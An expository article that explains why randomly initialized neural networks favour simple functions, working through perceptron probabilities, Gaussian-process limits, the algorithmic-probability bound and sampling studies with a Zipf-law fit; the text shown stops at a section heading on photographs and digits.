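# The simplicity bias of randomly initialized neural networks

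## What is the prior over functions of a random network?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as a string of bits or the pixel values of a photograph, passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer outputs a score, which the user reads as a label. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lowers the error on random batches of labelled examples.

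A network computes some function of its inputs even before training, and different weights usually give a different function, so choosing the weights at random also chooses a function at random. The resulting probability distribution over functions is called the network's prior because it exists before any data come in. Experiments and proofs, most of them from 2018 onwards, show that this distribution is very uneven, and that for many common architectures (arrangements of units and layers) a simple function tends to be much more probable than a complex one. This tendency is called simplicity bias. It interests researchers chiefly because it may explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still generalize, that is, give correct answers on inputs absent from training.

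### Why fitting the data is not enough

A large network can fit even randomly labeled data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. One of their networks had about 1.65 million weights. After training on the correct labels, without the data augmentation and weight penalties often used to reduce overfitting, it correctly classified every training photograph and 85.75% of the test photographs. They then gave the training photographs random labels and trained again with the same settings. The network again got every training label right, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing.

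Classical learning theory attributes good test results to the limits of the model class. If a learner can express only a small range of functions, a function that fits the training data probably captures a real pattern. That explanation fails for a network able to memorize noise. Such a network can also match all the correct training labels and still be wrong nearly everywhere else. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) conclude in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that when several models fit perfectly but disagree about new cases, the learner has to choose one, so it must have some preference among them.

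The preference for simple functions could come from the optimizer, which may reach some solutions more readily than others. It could also come from the architecture, if some functions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than others. *Deep lifts* (2026) is part of recent work that tries to distinguish these two sources. The prior over functions captures the combined contribution of the architecture and the distribution of starting weights.

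### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, made the idea exact. The parameter-function map sends θ, the full list of a network's parameters, to the function f_θ that the network computes. The parameters are the weights and any constants (threshold or bias terms) that units add to their sums. Many settings of θ give the same function. For instance, doubling every weight and constant in the last layer doubles the score but doesn't change its sign.

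The probability of a function f is the total probability of all the settings that produce it:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the probability density of the random draw, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the network computes f and 0 otherwise. If p is uniform over some region of weight space, P(f) is the fraction of that region's volume on which the network computes f. The obvious way to estimate P(f) is to draw many weight settings and count how often the network computes f.

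Researchers use two conventions to make the functions that networks compute countable. First, they threshold the network's raw score, which is a real number, so that a positive score counts as label 1 and anything else as label 0. Without this step, two random networks would almost never compute exactly the same function. Second, they compare networks only on a fixed, finite list of inputs, so a function is a string of labels, one per input. The list can contain every possible input if the inputs are short bit strings, but not if they are photographs. For photographs, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses the inputs in the training and test sets. Two networks that agree on all of those inputs count as the same function, even if they label other pictures differently.

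A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. There are 2^n such strings, so there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions. For n = 7, a common test case, a truth table has 128 entries and there are 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and 2,001 parameters, and checked that it can express almost all of these functions. If all functions were equally probable, ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute ten billion different functions. Learning would also be hopeless, because knowing 64 of the 128 entries would still leave 2^64 candidates, about 1.8 × 10^19, and exactly half of them would give 1 for any missing entry.

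### A perceptron with two inputs

A perceptron, which is a network with a single unit, is simple enough that we can work out by hand how the unevenness arises. A perceptron with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and no threshold term outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0, and 0 otherwise. We draw w₁ and w₂ independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero, such as a bell curve centred on zero.

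On input 00 the weighted sum is zero, so the output is always 0. The output on 10 depends on the sign of w₁, the output on 01 on the sign of w₂, and the output on 11 on the sign of w₁ + w₂. Each of the four combinations of signs for w₁ and w₂ has probability 1/4. If both weights are negative, the output is 0 on every input, and if both are positive, the function is OR. In the two cases where the signs differ, they determine the outputs on 10 and 01, but the output on 11 depends on which weight has the larger absolute value. Each is equally likely to be the larger, so each of these two cases splits into two functions with probability 1/8 each.

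| Weights | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| both negative | 0, 0, 0, 0 | constant 0 | 1/4 |
| both positive | 0, 1, 1, 1 | OR | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 1 | x₁ | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 0 | x₁ and not x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 1 | x₂ | 1/8 |
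| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 0 | x₂ and not x₁ | 1/8 |

A uniform distribution over the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs would give each a probability of 1/16. The perceptron instead gives two of them 1/4, four of them 1/8, and the other ten 0. Eight of those ten output 1 on 00, which the perceptron cannot do. The other two are AND, which would require two weights that are not positive but have a positive sum, and XOR ("exactly one input is 1"), which would require two positive weights whose sum is not positive.

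So the distribution is uneven, but the example is only weak evidence of a preference for simplicity. The constant function is the simplest possible and among the most likely, but OR is just as likely, and twice as likely as x₁, which ignores one input. In the table, the number of input combinations that receive a 1 is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probability 1/4 each. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that this pattern holds for any number of inputs.

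### Very wide networks

We can calculate a function's probability by hand only in toy cases, and we can't estimate it by counting random draws if it is as small as, say, 10^-30. A result about very wide networks gives another way to estimate such probabilities. Radford Neal found it in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) extended it to deep networks.

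Let the parameters be independent with mean zero, and let the variance of the weights shrink in proportion as the layers widen. In the limit of infinite width, the raw scores y = (y₁, …, yₙ) on any finite list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ then have a joint Gaussian distribution, with density

p(y) ∝ exp(−½ yᵀ K⁻¹ y)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix K is k(xᵢ, xⱼ), the covariance of the scores on those two inputs. A random function whose scores are jointly Gaussian on every finite list of inputs is called a Gaussian process, and k is its kernel. The scores are Gaussian by the central limit theorem, because each one is the sum of a huge number of independent contributions. The kernel depends on the network's depth, its activation function and the variances of its weights and constants, and it can be computed layer by layer without sampling any networks.

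Labels come from the signs of the scores, so the probability of a labelling is the probability that a Gaussian vector has a given pattern of signs. For two inputs whose scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, the probability that they get the same label is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 0.5 for uncorrelated scores and about 0.86 for a correlation of 0.9. There is no such simple formula for long lists of inputs, so researchers approximate the probability.

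Real networks have finite width, so the limit may describe them only approximately. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the two on ten images of handwritten digits. They drew ten million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units, and the frequencies of the labellings agreed closely with those from the Gaussian process. However, ten is a very small number of inputs. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, examine a bound for networks with one hidden layer. On a fixed list of inputs, the distance between the network's scores and their Gaussian limit is at most a constant divided by the square root of the width. The constant can grow with the number of inputs. For polynomial activation functions, it grows at most like the square root of that number, so the width has to grow about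 as fast as the number of inputs for the bound to stay informative.

### Complexity, fit and the posterior

A claim that the prior favours simple functions needs a measure of simplicity. The theoretical standard is Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object, here a truth table. A table of 128 zeros has a short program ("print 0 128 times"), while a table filled in by coin tosses usually has none much shorter than itself. Simple tables are rare, because there are fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^128 tables can have such a short program. Random networks can therefore often compute complex functions even if one simple function is far more probable than one complex function, because there are so many complex ones. K cannot be computed in general. Any program that outputs the table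 gives an upper limit on K, but no procedure can establish in every case that there is no shorter one. Changing the programming language also shifts K by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for very long strings but can matter a good deal for 128 bits.

Jürgen Schmidhuber connected this measure to neural networks in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997). His method searched for networks that short, fast programs can generate, and on certain toy problems these networks generalized better than those trained with earlier learning algorithms. Schmidhuber built the preference for simplicity into the search, whereas the later work on random networks concerns a preference that arises without being designed.

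The data are a training set S of inputs with their labels. The likelihood P(S | f) is the probability of those labels if f is the true rule. Mingard, Rees and colleagues study networks that make no error on S, and they use the strictest likelihood, which is 1 if f matches every label in S and 0 otherwise.

The marginal likelihood, P(S), is the probability that a random network labels the whole training set S correctly. It equals the sum of P(f) over all the functions f that fit S. If the perceptron's training set is the single input 11 with label 1, the functions that fit are OR, x₁ and x₂, so P(S) = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. Drawing random networks until one fits takes 1/P(S) draws on average. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) uses this relation to argue that a few draws can be enough when the target is simple.

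The Bayesian posterior, P(f | S), is the prior restricted to the functions that fit the data and rescaled to sum to 1. For a function that fits, it is P(f)/P(S), so these functions keep their relative probabilities. In the perceptron example, OR has posterior probability 1/2, and x₁ and x₂ have 1/4 each. On the unseen input 10, OR and x₁ give 1 and x₂ gives 0, so the posterior predicts a 1 with probability 3/4. A uniform prior over all 16 functions would have given 1/2. Whether SGD finds functions with similar probabilities is an empirical question, since SGD does not work by drawing random weights until some fit the data.

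A preference for some functions over others helps a learner only on targets that suit it. For every target on which the learner labels an unseen input correctly, another target differs only in that label, so averaged over all targets, no learner does better than guessing. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the general "no free lunch" lesson that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which work in some circumstances and fail in others, and a preference for simple functions is one such assumption.

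### Bias at initialization and the order of learning

The phrase "simplicity bias" is also used in claims about training. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses it for the kind of solution that training converges to. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) includes in it the observation that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, typically learn low-order interactions (patterns that involve few parts of the input at once) before higher-order ones.

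The bias at initialization is a property of an architecture and the distribution its weights are drawn from, so it doesn't depend on training. Someone who draws random weights until a network fits the data gets the full effect of the prior, though the network has not learned any pattern before another. Conversely, a training procedure could learn simple patterns first even if it started from a distribution that favoured complex functions. If a trained network ends up with a simple function, either the prior or the training procedure could therefore be the source, and telling them apart requires measuring the prior itself.

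## Why would random weights be expected to give simple functions?

A theorem about random computer programs, from outside machine learning, gave Valle Pérez and colleagues a reason to expect simplicity bias. Suppose someone chooses each bit of a program by tossing a coin, then runs the program on a universal computer, which can carry out any procedure that any computer can. Most random programs do nothing of interest, but some print a string and stop. The algorithmic probability P(x) of a string x is the probability that a random program prints x and stops.

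No program the machine accepts is the beginning of another, so a particular program of l bits has probability 2^-l. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, so P(x) is at least 2^-K(x), and strings with short programs are comparatively common.

It is harder to rule out that a string without a short program could still be common because a huge number of long programs print it. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that this cannot happen. His coding theorem is

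2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + O(1))

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) puts the upper limit in words: if many programs produce a string, some short program produces it too. Up to a constant factor, each extra bit of complexity halves the probability.

### From programs to other maps

A neural network of fixed size gives an answer after a fixed number of steps, whatever its weights, whereas a universal computer runs forever on some programs. The network is therefore not a universal computer. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, extended the coding theorem's upper bound to computable maps, which turn every input into an output in finite time. They proved it by giving a method for describing common outputs briefly.

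Let f be such a map on inputs of n bits, and let P(x) now be the fraction of inputs that give the output x. Anyone who has f and n can run through all the inputs and list every output with its probability. The instructions for doing this are short and are the same for every x. A standard method, the Shannon–Fano–Elias code, then gives each output on the list a code word of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits. An output that a quarter of the inputs produce gets 3 bits, and one that a thousandth of them produce gets about 11. The code word and the instructions together make a program for x. So K(x | f, n), the length of the shortest program for x when f and n come free, exceeds −log₂ P(x) by at most a constant. Rearranging gives

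P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | f, n) + O(1))

This bound holds for every computable map, even one that doesn't favor outputs we would ordinarily call simple, because it measures complexity relative to the map. Any output that f produces often is easy to describe given f. Dingle and colleagues therefore add the condition that the map itself be simple, meaning that K(f) + K(n) is much smaller than K(x) for a typical output x. Knowing f and n then shortens the description of x very little, so K(x | f, n) is close to K(x), and K(x) can replace it in the bound.

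The last step replaces K, which nobody can compute, with an estimate K̃. Dingle and colleagues mostly used Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which counts the distinct phrases that a compression algorithm needs to build a string. This gives the simplicity-bias bound:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x, and they absorb both the unknown O(1) term and the mismatch between K̃ and K. Dingle and colleagues, who write b with the opposite sign, estimate a by arguing that at maximum complexity the bound should fall to about the average probability of an output, 1/N_O, where N_O is the number of possible outputs. With their default guess of b = 0, this gives a ≈ log₂(N_O) / max K̃. A small sample of outputs can improve the guess for b. This last form of the bound is a conjecture supported by tests, since no theorem guarantees that K̃ tracks K.

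The bound needs some further conditions:

- There must be many more inputs than outputs, or the probabilities have no room to vary.
- There must be many outputs, because in a small set the unknown constants can outweigh the differences in complexity.
- The map must be nonlinear, since linear maps show no bias.
- The map must not produce mainly pseudorandom strings such as the digits of π. A short program generates these, but a compression algorithm rates them as complex, so they could be common and still have a high K̃.

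### RNA folding, and a map that fails

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, and it folds as some of them bond to others. Chains of 55 nucleotides have about 1.3 × 10^33 possible sequences but only about 10^13 folded structures. The bonding rules do not change with the length of the chain, so the map from sequence to structure is simple. Dingle and colleagues folded 20,000 random sequences with standard software, wrote each structure as a string of 110 bits and measured its LZ complexity. They estimated the probability of each structure with a separate sampling method, because there were far too many sequences to count.

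They calculated the slope, a = 0.32, from the number of structures and an estimate of the greatest complexity, and used the sample only to set b. The resulting line followed the upper edge of the data well. The map is also very uneven, with about 0.1% of the structures accounting for more than half of the sequences. The pattern was much less clear for chains of around ten nucleotides, as one would expect from the condition on the number of outputs. Other researchers have since found similar patterns in other systems. In 2025, *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* listed protein structures, finite state machines and dynamical systems among the examples.

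Dingle and colleagues also built a map that is strongly biased but not towards simplicity. It multiplies a 32-bit input by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix, whose entries are randomly chosen to be −1 or +1, and records whether each entry of the result is negative. Over half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, yet an output's probability did not correlate with its complexity. The matrix takes 1,024 bits to specify and an output only 32, so the details of the matrix largely determine which outputs are common. When they built the matrix by repeatedly shifting a single simple row, simplicity bias appeared.

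### Does a neural network meet the conditions?

The random matrix map resembles one layer of a network with fixed weights and varying data. The parameter-function map instead takes the weights as input and fixes only the architecture. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this map is simple because it only involves putting a list of weights into the architecture and evaluating the network on every bit string. The length of this procedure's description grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits n, while a typical truth table takes 2^n bits to describe.

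The network easily meets the conditions on numbers. If each of the 2,001 parameters in the seven-input network is a 32-bit number, there are 2^64,032 settings for at most 2^128 functions. The network is also nonlinear. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the condition about pseudorandom outputs perhaps the least understood. As evidence that the network meets it, they report that their samples contained no function with both high probability and high LZ complexity. This is reasonable evidence about the network, but the bound predicts the absence of such functions, so relying on that absence to show that the condition holds weakens the claim to have predicted the result.

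The map may not be simple enough for the argument to apply. The argument describes what happens as n grows, but at n = 7, a program that builds and runs a network would be longer than the 128-bit truth table in most programming languages. When the inputs are photographs, the map also includes the fixed list of pictures, because the labels can't be computed without it. A thousand CIFAR-10 photographs take up about 25 million bits uncompressed, while a two-class labelling of them takes up 1,000 bits. The bound therefore limits only the labelling's complexity relative to the pictures. A rule like "label the bright pictures 1" is simple in that sense, but the string of labels it produces may look random.

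Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove the unknown constants are negligible only in the limit of very complex outputs. They conjecture that the result holds well outside the range where it can be proved, because the bound works well in practice for systems far from that limit and other researchers have had some success applying the full coding theorem to very short strings.

There is also a dispute about which kind of simplicity is involved. Sterkenburg objects to treating a network's prior as a stand-in for "the" universal prior over programs, because any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length and so favours what is simple by that measure. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), which argues separately that keeping weights small favours algorithmically simple functions, raises the related difficulty that, on finite data, someone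 could choose a programming language to fit any notion of simplicity. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, argue that the choice of language matters mainly for outputs of low complexity, but this does little to resolve the difficulty for a 128-bit truth table.

### What the bound leaves open

Even if a network meets every condition, the bound does not establish that its prior is biased. A map with no bias also satisfies the bound, because its uniform distribution gives every output probability 1/N_O and the bound with b = 0 never falls below that. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the argument does not prove that maps are biased, only that any bias will follow the bound.

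*Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) examines the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x by μx(1 − x). Alaskandarani and Dingle converted the sequences it produces into bit strings. When μ varied from 0 to 4, the strings' probabilities closely followed the bound, apart from sampling noise among the rare, complex strings. When μ was fixed at 4, all strings were about equally likely. The formula is equally short and nonlinear in both cases, so a short description and nonlinearity are not enough to produce a bias. Alaskandarani and Dingle therefore treat strong bias as a separate prerequisite for simplicity bias, and they note that nobody yet fully understands which maps show it.

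The bound also predicts little difference between architectures. The architecture enters only through a and b, and a depends on the number of functions and their greatest complexity, which are the same for any two networks that can express every Boolean function of seven inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that adding parameters should hardly change P(f) once a network is expressive enough. But Mingard and colleagues report that the bias breaks down for some activation functions and settings. Such a network is still a simple, redundant and nonlinear map, so these conditions can't explain why the bias breaks down.

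### Simple outputs that almost never occur

A universal computer running random programs produces every simple string fairly often, because each has a short program that is likely to be drawn. A more limited map may have no short way to produce a given string, and the bound for such maps limits probability only from above. Simple outputs can therefore be rare, and in practice many are. In each of the four maps that Alaskandarani and Dingle examined, the plot of probability against complexity forms a triangle, with some outputs along the bound and many simple ones far below it. Earlier studies had found the same pattern with other complexity measures and in maps small enough to check every input, so neither the LZ complexity measure nor sparse sampling can fully explain it.

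To measure how much this weakens prediction, they drew 10,000 pairs of outputs from each map and predicted that the simpler output in each pair would be more probable, guessing at random when the complexities were equal. If complexity had no predictive value, the accuracy would be 50%.

| Map | Accuracy, pairs from random inputs | Accuracy, pairs drawn evenly from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Finite state transducer | 79% | 63% |
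| World Bank time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA structures | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

Random inputs mostly produce the more probable outputs. These tend to lie close to the bound, so prediction works better for them. The values in the right-hand column are probably too high for every map except the transducer, because the samples of the other maps missed many rare outputs.

Each map has its own obstacles to producing some simple outputs. A finite state transducer, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads and writes bits, rarely writes 15 zeros followed by 15 ones because it would have to count to 15. In the time series strings, each bit records whether a value is above or below the series average. A string of 1s with one 0 in the middle is simple, but it requires a single very low value among high values.

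*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) shows that a perceptron has such obstacles too, using an example with seven inputs. One function outputs 1 only on 1000000 and 0100000, and another only on 1000000 and 0111111. The second is much less probable, although their complexities are similar. A perceptron's scores on overlapping inputs are correlated, and 0111111 overlaps with so many others that it seldom gets a different label from most of them. In the extreme case, a simple function has probability zero, as XOR does for the two-input perceptron.

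The main reply to this weakness is that the outputs far below the bound have a small combined probability, even though individual simple outputs may be very improbable. If an output's probability is at least Δ bits below the bound, meaning smaller by a factor of at least 2^Δ, then P(x) ≤ 2^(−Δ) × 2^(−K(x | f, n) + O(1)). The terms 2^(−K(x | f, n)) add up to at most 1 over all outputs, which is a general property of codes in which no codeword is the start of another. The combined probability of the outputs at least Δ bits below the bound is therefore at most 2^(−Δ + O(1)).

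Dingle and colleagues checked this on eight maps, including a small neural network, and the combined probability fell roughly as predicted. But in the maps for which they measured the constant, it typically multiplied the limit by 10 to 100, so outputs ten bits below the bound could still have a combined probability of 1% to 10%.

They also explain which inputs produce the rare simple outputs. One can specify an input by naming its output and its position among all the inputs that produce that output. If the output is simple and few inputs produce it, this description is short, so those inputs must be simple too, and simple inputs are scarce. In a test of all RNA sequences of length 15, of which there are roughly one billion, two symmetric structures had the same estimated complexity, but one was about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer structure contains several isolated bonds,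 which are hard to form, and only specially ordered sequences produce it. Taking input complexity into account improved predictions for RNA and for the transducer, but less clearly for the perceptron.

So a random network will usually compute a function near the bound. This does not help a learner whose target is one of the simple functions that its architecture hardly ever produces.

### Spare parameters

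Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, accepts the argument from program length but calls it abstract and non-constructive, and looks for a direct cause. The paper's main point is that building a function at random differs from picking one at random from a list of all functions. Its rigorous example uses large random trees of AND and OR gates, whose leaves are input variables or their negations. Such a tree computes a given function with probability at least of the order of (1/8n)^L, where n is the number of variables and L is the smallest number of gates that can compute the function. For seven variables and ten gates, that is around 10^-18, whereas picking uniformly from all 2^128 functions would give each a probability of about 3 × 10^-39. A large tree can compute a simple function in very many ways, since one contradictory piece, such as "x and not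 x", can switch off a whole branch.

Berchenko proposes separate mechanisms for width and depth. A very wide random network behaves as a Gaussian process, which Berchenko regards as a simple, well-behaved function of the input. In a very deep network, repeated layers can drive every input towards the same final value, so the network computes a constant. For ReLU networks of fixed width without threshold terms, the probability of this approaches 1 as layers are added. The argument about width is weaker. If a Gaussian process had uncorrelated scores on different inputs, it would label each input independently at random, so any simplicity has to come from the kernel, which sets those correlations.

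Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, count the spare weights explicitly. Take a network with d₀ inputs, one hidden layer of d₁ units and no threshold terms, and draw each weight with equal probability from Q values, one of which is zero. Suppose that a narrower network with d₁* hidden units computes f. The wide network also computes f if d₁* of its units copy the narrow network's weights and every other hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then be anything. This fixes d₀d₁* + d₁ weights and leaves the rest free, so

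P(f) ≥ Q^(−(d₀d₁* + d₁))

With seven inputs, 40 hidden units and weights of −1, 0 or 1, fixing 54 of the 320 weights is enough to compute a function that needs only two units. Such a function therefore has a probability of at least 3^-54, or about 1.7 × 10^-26, which is more than a trillion times what it would be if all functions were equally likely. This proves that the prior is not uniform, which the simplicity-bias bound could not do. For a function that needs 20 units, the same formula gives a lower bound of about 10^-86, which is too far below the uniform probability to be useful.

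The guarantee also depends on the network's width, the number of values each weight can take, and the number of inputs. Each spare unit requires one more weight to be zero, so the limit falls as the network widens. With 256 possible values per weight, the two-unit function has a limit of 2^-432, well below an even share of 2^-128. With more inputs, the limit can exceed an even share because the number of functions grows so quickly. With ten inputs, the limit is 2^-480 and an even share is only 2^-1024.

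For deeper networks, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that the narrow network has the same depth and that the activation function maps zero to zero, as ReLU does. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution are almost never exactly zero, and for these they prove a similar result only for two-layer networks, with the further assumption that the narrow network classifies its inputs with some margin. Throughout, a function is simple if a few units can compute it, and a function with a short program may still need many units.

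## What do experiments that sample random networks find?

The simplicity-bias bound limits how common a complex function can be, and counting spare weights shows that some simple functions must be fairly common. Neither gives the actual probabilities. Experiments can estimate these directly by drawing random networks and counting how often they compute each function.

### Ten billion random networks

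Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with the seven-input network described earlier, which has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. For each draw, they chose all the parameters at random, ran the network on all 128 possible inputs and recorded the string of 128 labels. Their largest sample had 10^10 draws. They also took samples of 10^7 draws with other Gaussian and uniform weight distributions of several variances, to check whether the result depended on how the weights were chosen.

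Many functions appeared repeatedly in the samples, with every weight distribution and architecture tested. If every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats.

The functions that came up most often were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted each function's probability against its LZ complexity, the compression-based estimate introduced above. The highest probability at each complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased. They fitted the simplicity-bias bound to these maximum values and got a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0, which means the bound falls by a factor of ten for about every nine units of complexity. The two constant functions have the lowest possible complexity, 7, where the fitted bound is about 16%.

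### The Zipf law

If we rank the sampled functions from most to least common and plot probability against rank on logarithmic axes, the points approach a straight line with a slope of −1. Probability is therefore inversely proportional to rank, a pattern called Zipf's law that is best known from word frequencies. A function of rank 2,000 is half as probable as one of rank 1,000.

The law has the form P(r) = c/r, and c follows from the requirement that all the probabilities add up to 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N is close to ln N when N is large, so c is about 1/ln N. N is presumably close to 2^128, because the network managed to fit all 1,000 Boolean functions that Valle Pérez and colleagues picked at random. This gives

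P(r) = 1/(ln(2^128) r) ≈ 1/(88.7 r)

The formula has no constant left to adjust, and it still runs close to the measured points.

For the most common function, r = 1, it predicts a probability of 1/88.7, or about 1.1%. Valle Pérez and colleagues show the observed frequencies only in a plot, but results for related systems suggest that the law is unreliable at the very top of the ranking:

- A perceptron with seven inputs and no threshold term computes the constant 0 with probability exactly 1/128, or 0.78%. The line that Mingard and colleagues fitted to such perceptrons in 2019 gives 0.49% for the top rank.
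- For ReLU networks without threshold terms, they proved that the constant 0 has a probability of at least 0.78%. They also found that it climbs towards 50% as layers are added, so the prediction of 1.1% must be far too low for very deep networks of this kind.
- *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, a blog post by one of the researchers involved in this work, describes ten million random networks that sorted 100 handwritten digits into two classes. There are 2^100 ways to do this, for which the formula predicts a top probability of 1.4%. The post gives probabilities as high as 5%.

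For the rarest function, at rank r = 2^128, the formula gives a probability of about 3 × 10^-41. The most common function is therefore 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, times as probable as the rarest. The estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude comes from this ratio. Mingard and colleagues (2025) put the range at "38 or so".

The formula also implies that only about 1% of the functions are more probable than they would be under a uniform distribution. Together, these functions have about 95% of the total probability.

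### How much of the range is extrapolated?

The sample of ten billion draws covers only about eight of the 39 orders of magnitude, from roughly 10^-2 to 10^-10, and the other thirty or so come from extending the line. A function with a probability far below 10^-10 will almost certainly not appear in the sample. If one does appear, its estimated probability is 10^-10, however small the true value. Valle Pérez and colleagues compare samples of 10^6, 10^7 and 10^8 draws and show that the rarest functions in each sample look more probable than they are. For this reason, their plots usually omit functions seen only once.

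If the Zipf law holds at every rank, functions with a probability of at least 10^-10 account for only about 22% of the total probability. Nearly four out of five random networks would then compute a function too rare to measure individually, even with ten billion draws.

The good match between the formula and the data is only weak evidence about the far end of the line, because N affects the line's height only through its logarithm. If the network could express 10^35 or 10^42 functions, the line would move by about 10%, which is hard to notice on a plot that covers eight orders of magnitude.

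The fitted bound in the plot of probability against complexity can't confirm the full range of probabilities either. The highest LZ complexity that Mingard and colleagues found among 10^8 random strings of 128 bits was 179. At that complexity, the bound allows a probability of 3 × 10^-21, which is 18 orders of magnitude above the uniform value of 3 × 10^-39. The two values don't contradict each other, because the bound is only an upper limit.

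### Checks on smaller systems

A perceptron can express far fewer functions than a network with hidden layers, so the extrapolation can be tested against a known total. In 2019 Mingard and colleagues sampled 10^8 random perceptrons with seven inputs and a threshold term. The best-fitting line had a slope of −0.85 instead of −1. They extended it until the probabilities added up to 1, which gave 7.63 billion functions, or 91% of the true number. This is an impressive result, though the line had to extend only a few orders of magnitude beyond the data. With five inputs and no threshold term, they could find every function the perceptron can express, and the probabilities of the rarest functions departed from the line.

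*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the 2025 paper, includes experiments with only four inputs in its appendices. There are 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, so if all were equally probable, each would appear about 1,500 times in 10^8 draws. Some functions appeared far less often than that in draws from a ten-layer network with tanh activations. At this size, the experiments show without extrapolation that the prior makes some functions much rarer than a uniform distribution would.

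Even with five input bits, 10^8 random draws can be too few to test whether a network favors a simple function. One very simple function outputs 1 exactly when the last two bits are equal. It never appeared in 10^8 draws, so its probability is probably below 3 × 10^-8. A uniform choice among all functions of five bits would produce it with probability about 2 × 10^-10, so the sample can't establish whether the network makes it more or less likely than that.

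The preprint also gives a way to estimate the probabilities of functions that are too rare to count. Mingard and colleagues group functions by complexity, then divide the share of draws that fall into a group by the number of functions in it to get their average probability. This works even if no function in the group ever appears twice. For example, if 1% of draws fall into a group that contains half of all the seven-input functions, the average probability in that group is about 6 × 10^-41.

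This estimate doesn't assume the Zipf law, and Mingard and colleagues cite it when they describe the range as 38 or so orders of magnitude. They call the approximation crude. It relies on an extrapolated count of the very simple functions, and it averages over groups whose members can differ greatly in probability, since some simple functions are very improbable. Still, for the complex functions, which make up nearly the whole list, this estimate is better evidence than a line extrapolated from the most common functions.

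### Later samples of the same system

Two later studies repeated the seven-input experiment with different networks. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues sampled 10^8 networks with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units. A layer that size can provably express every function of seven bits. The Zipf formula, again with N = 2^128, fit the probabilities well at higher ranks.

In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues used networks with ten hidden layers of 40 units, again with 10^8 draws for each setting. Most of these networks used tanh, whose bias depends on the scale of the weights. For comparison, they included a ReLU network, whose bias barely changed with the scale. According to the preprint, both the ReLU network and the tanh network with the smallest weights tested followed the Zipf line closely.

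So the pattern holds for one, two and ten hidden layers, but all three studies come from overlapping teams at Oxford. The original 10^10 draws seem to be the largest published sample of this system. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* still cited the original study in June 2026 for the claim that the probabilities of functions differ by orders of magnitude. Taking a thousand times as many draws would extend the measured range by only three orders of magnitude.

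### Photographs and handwritten digits

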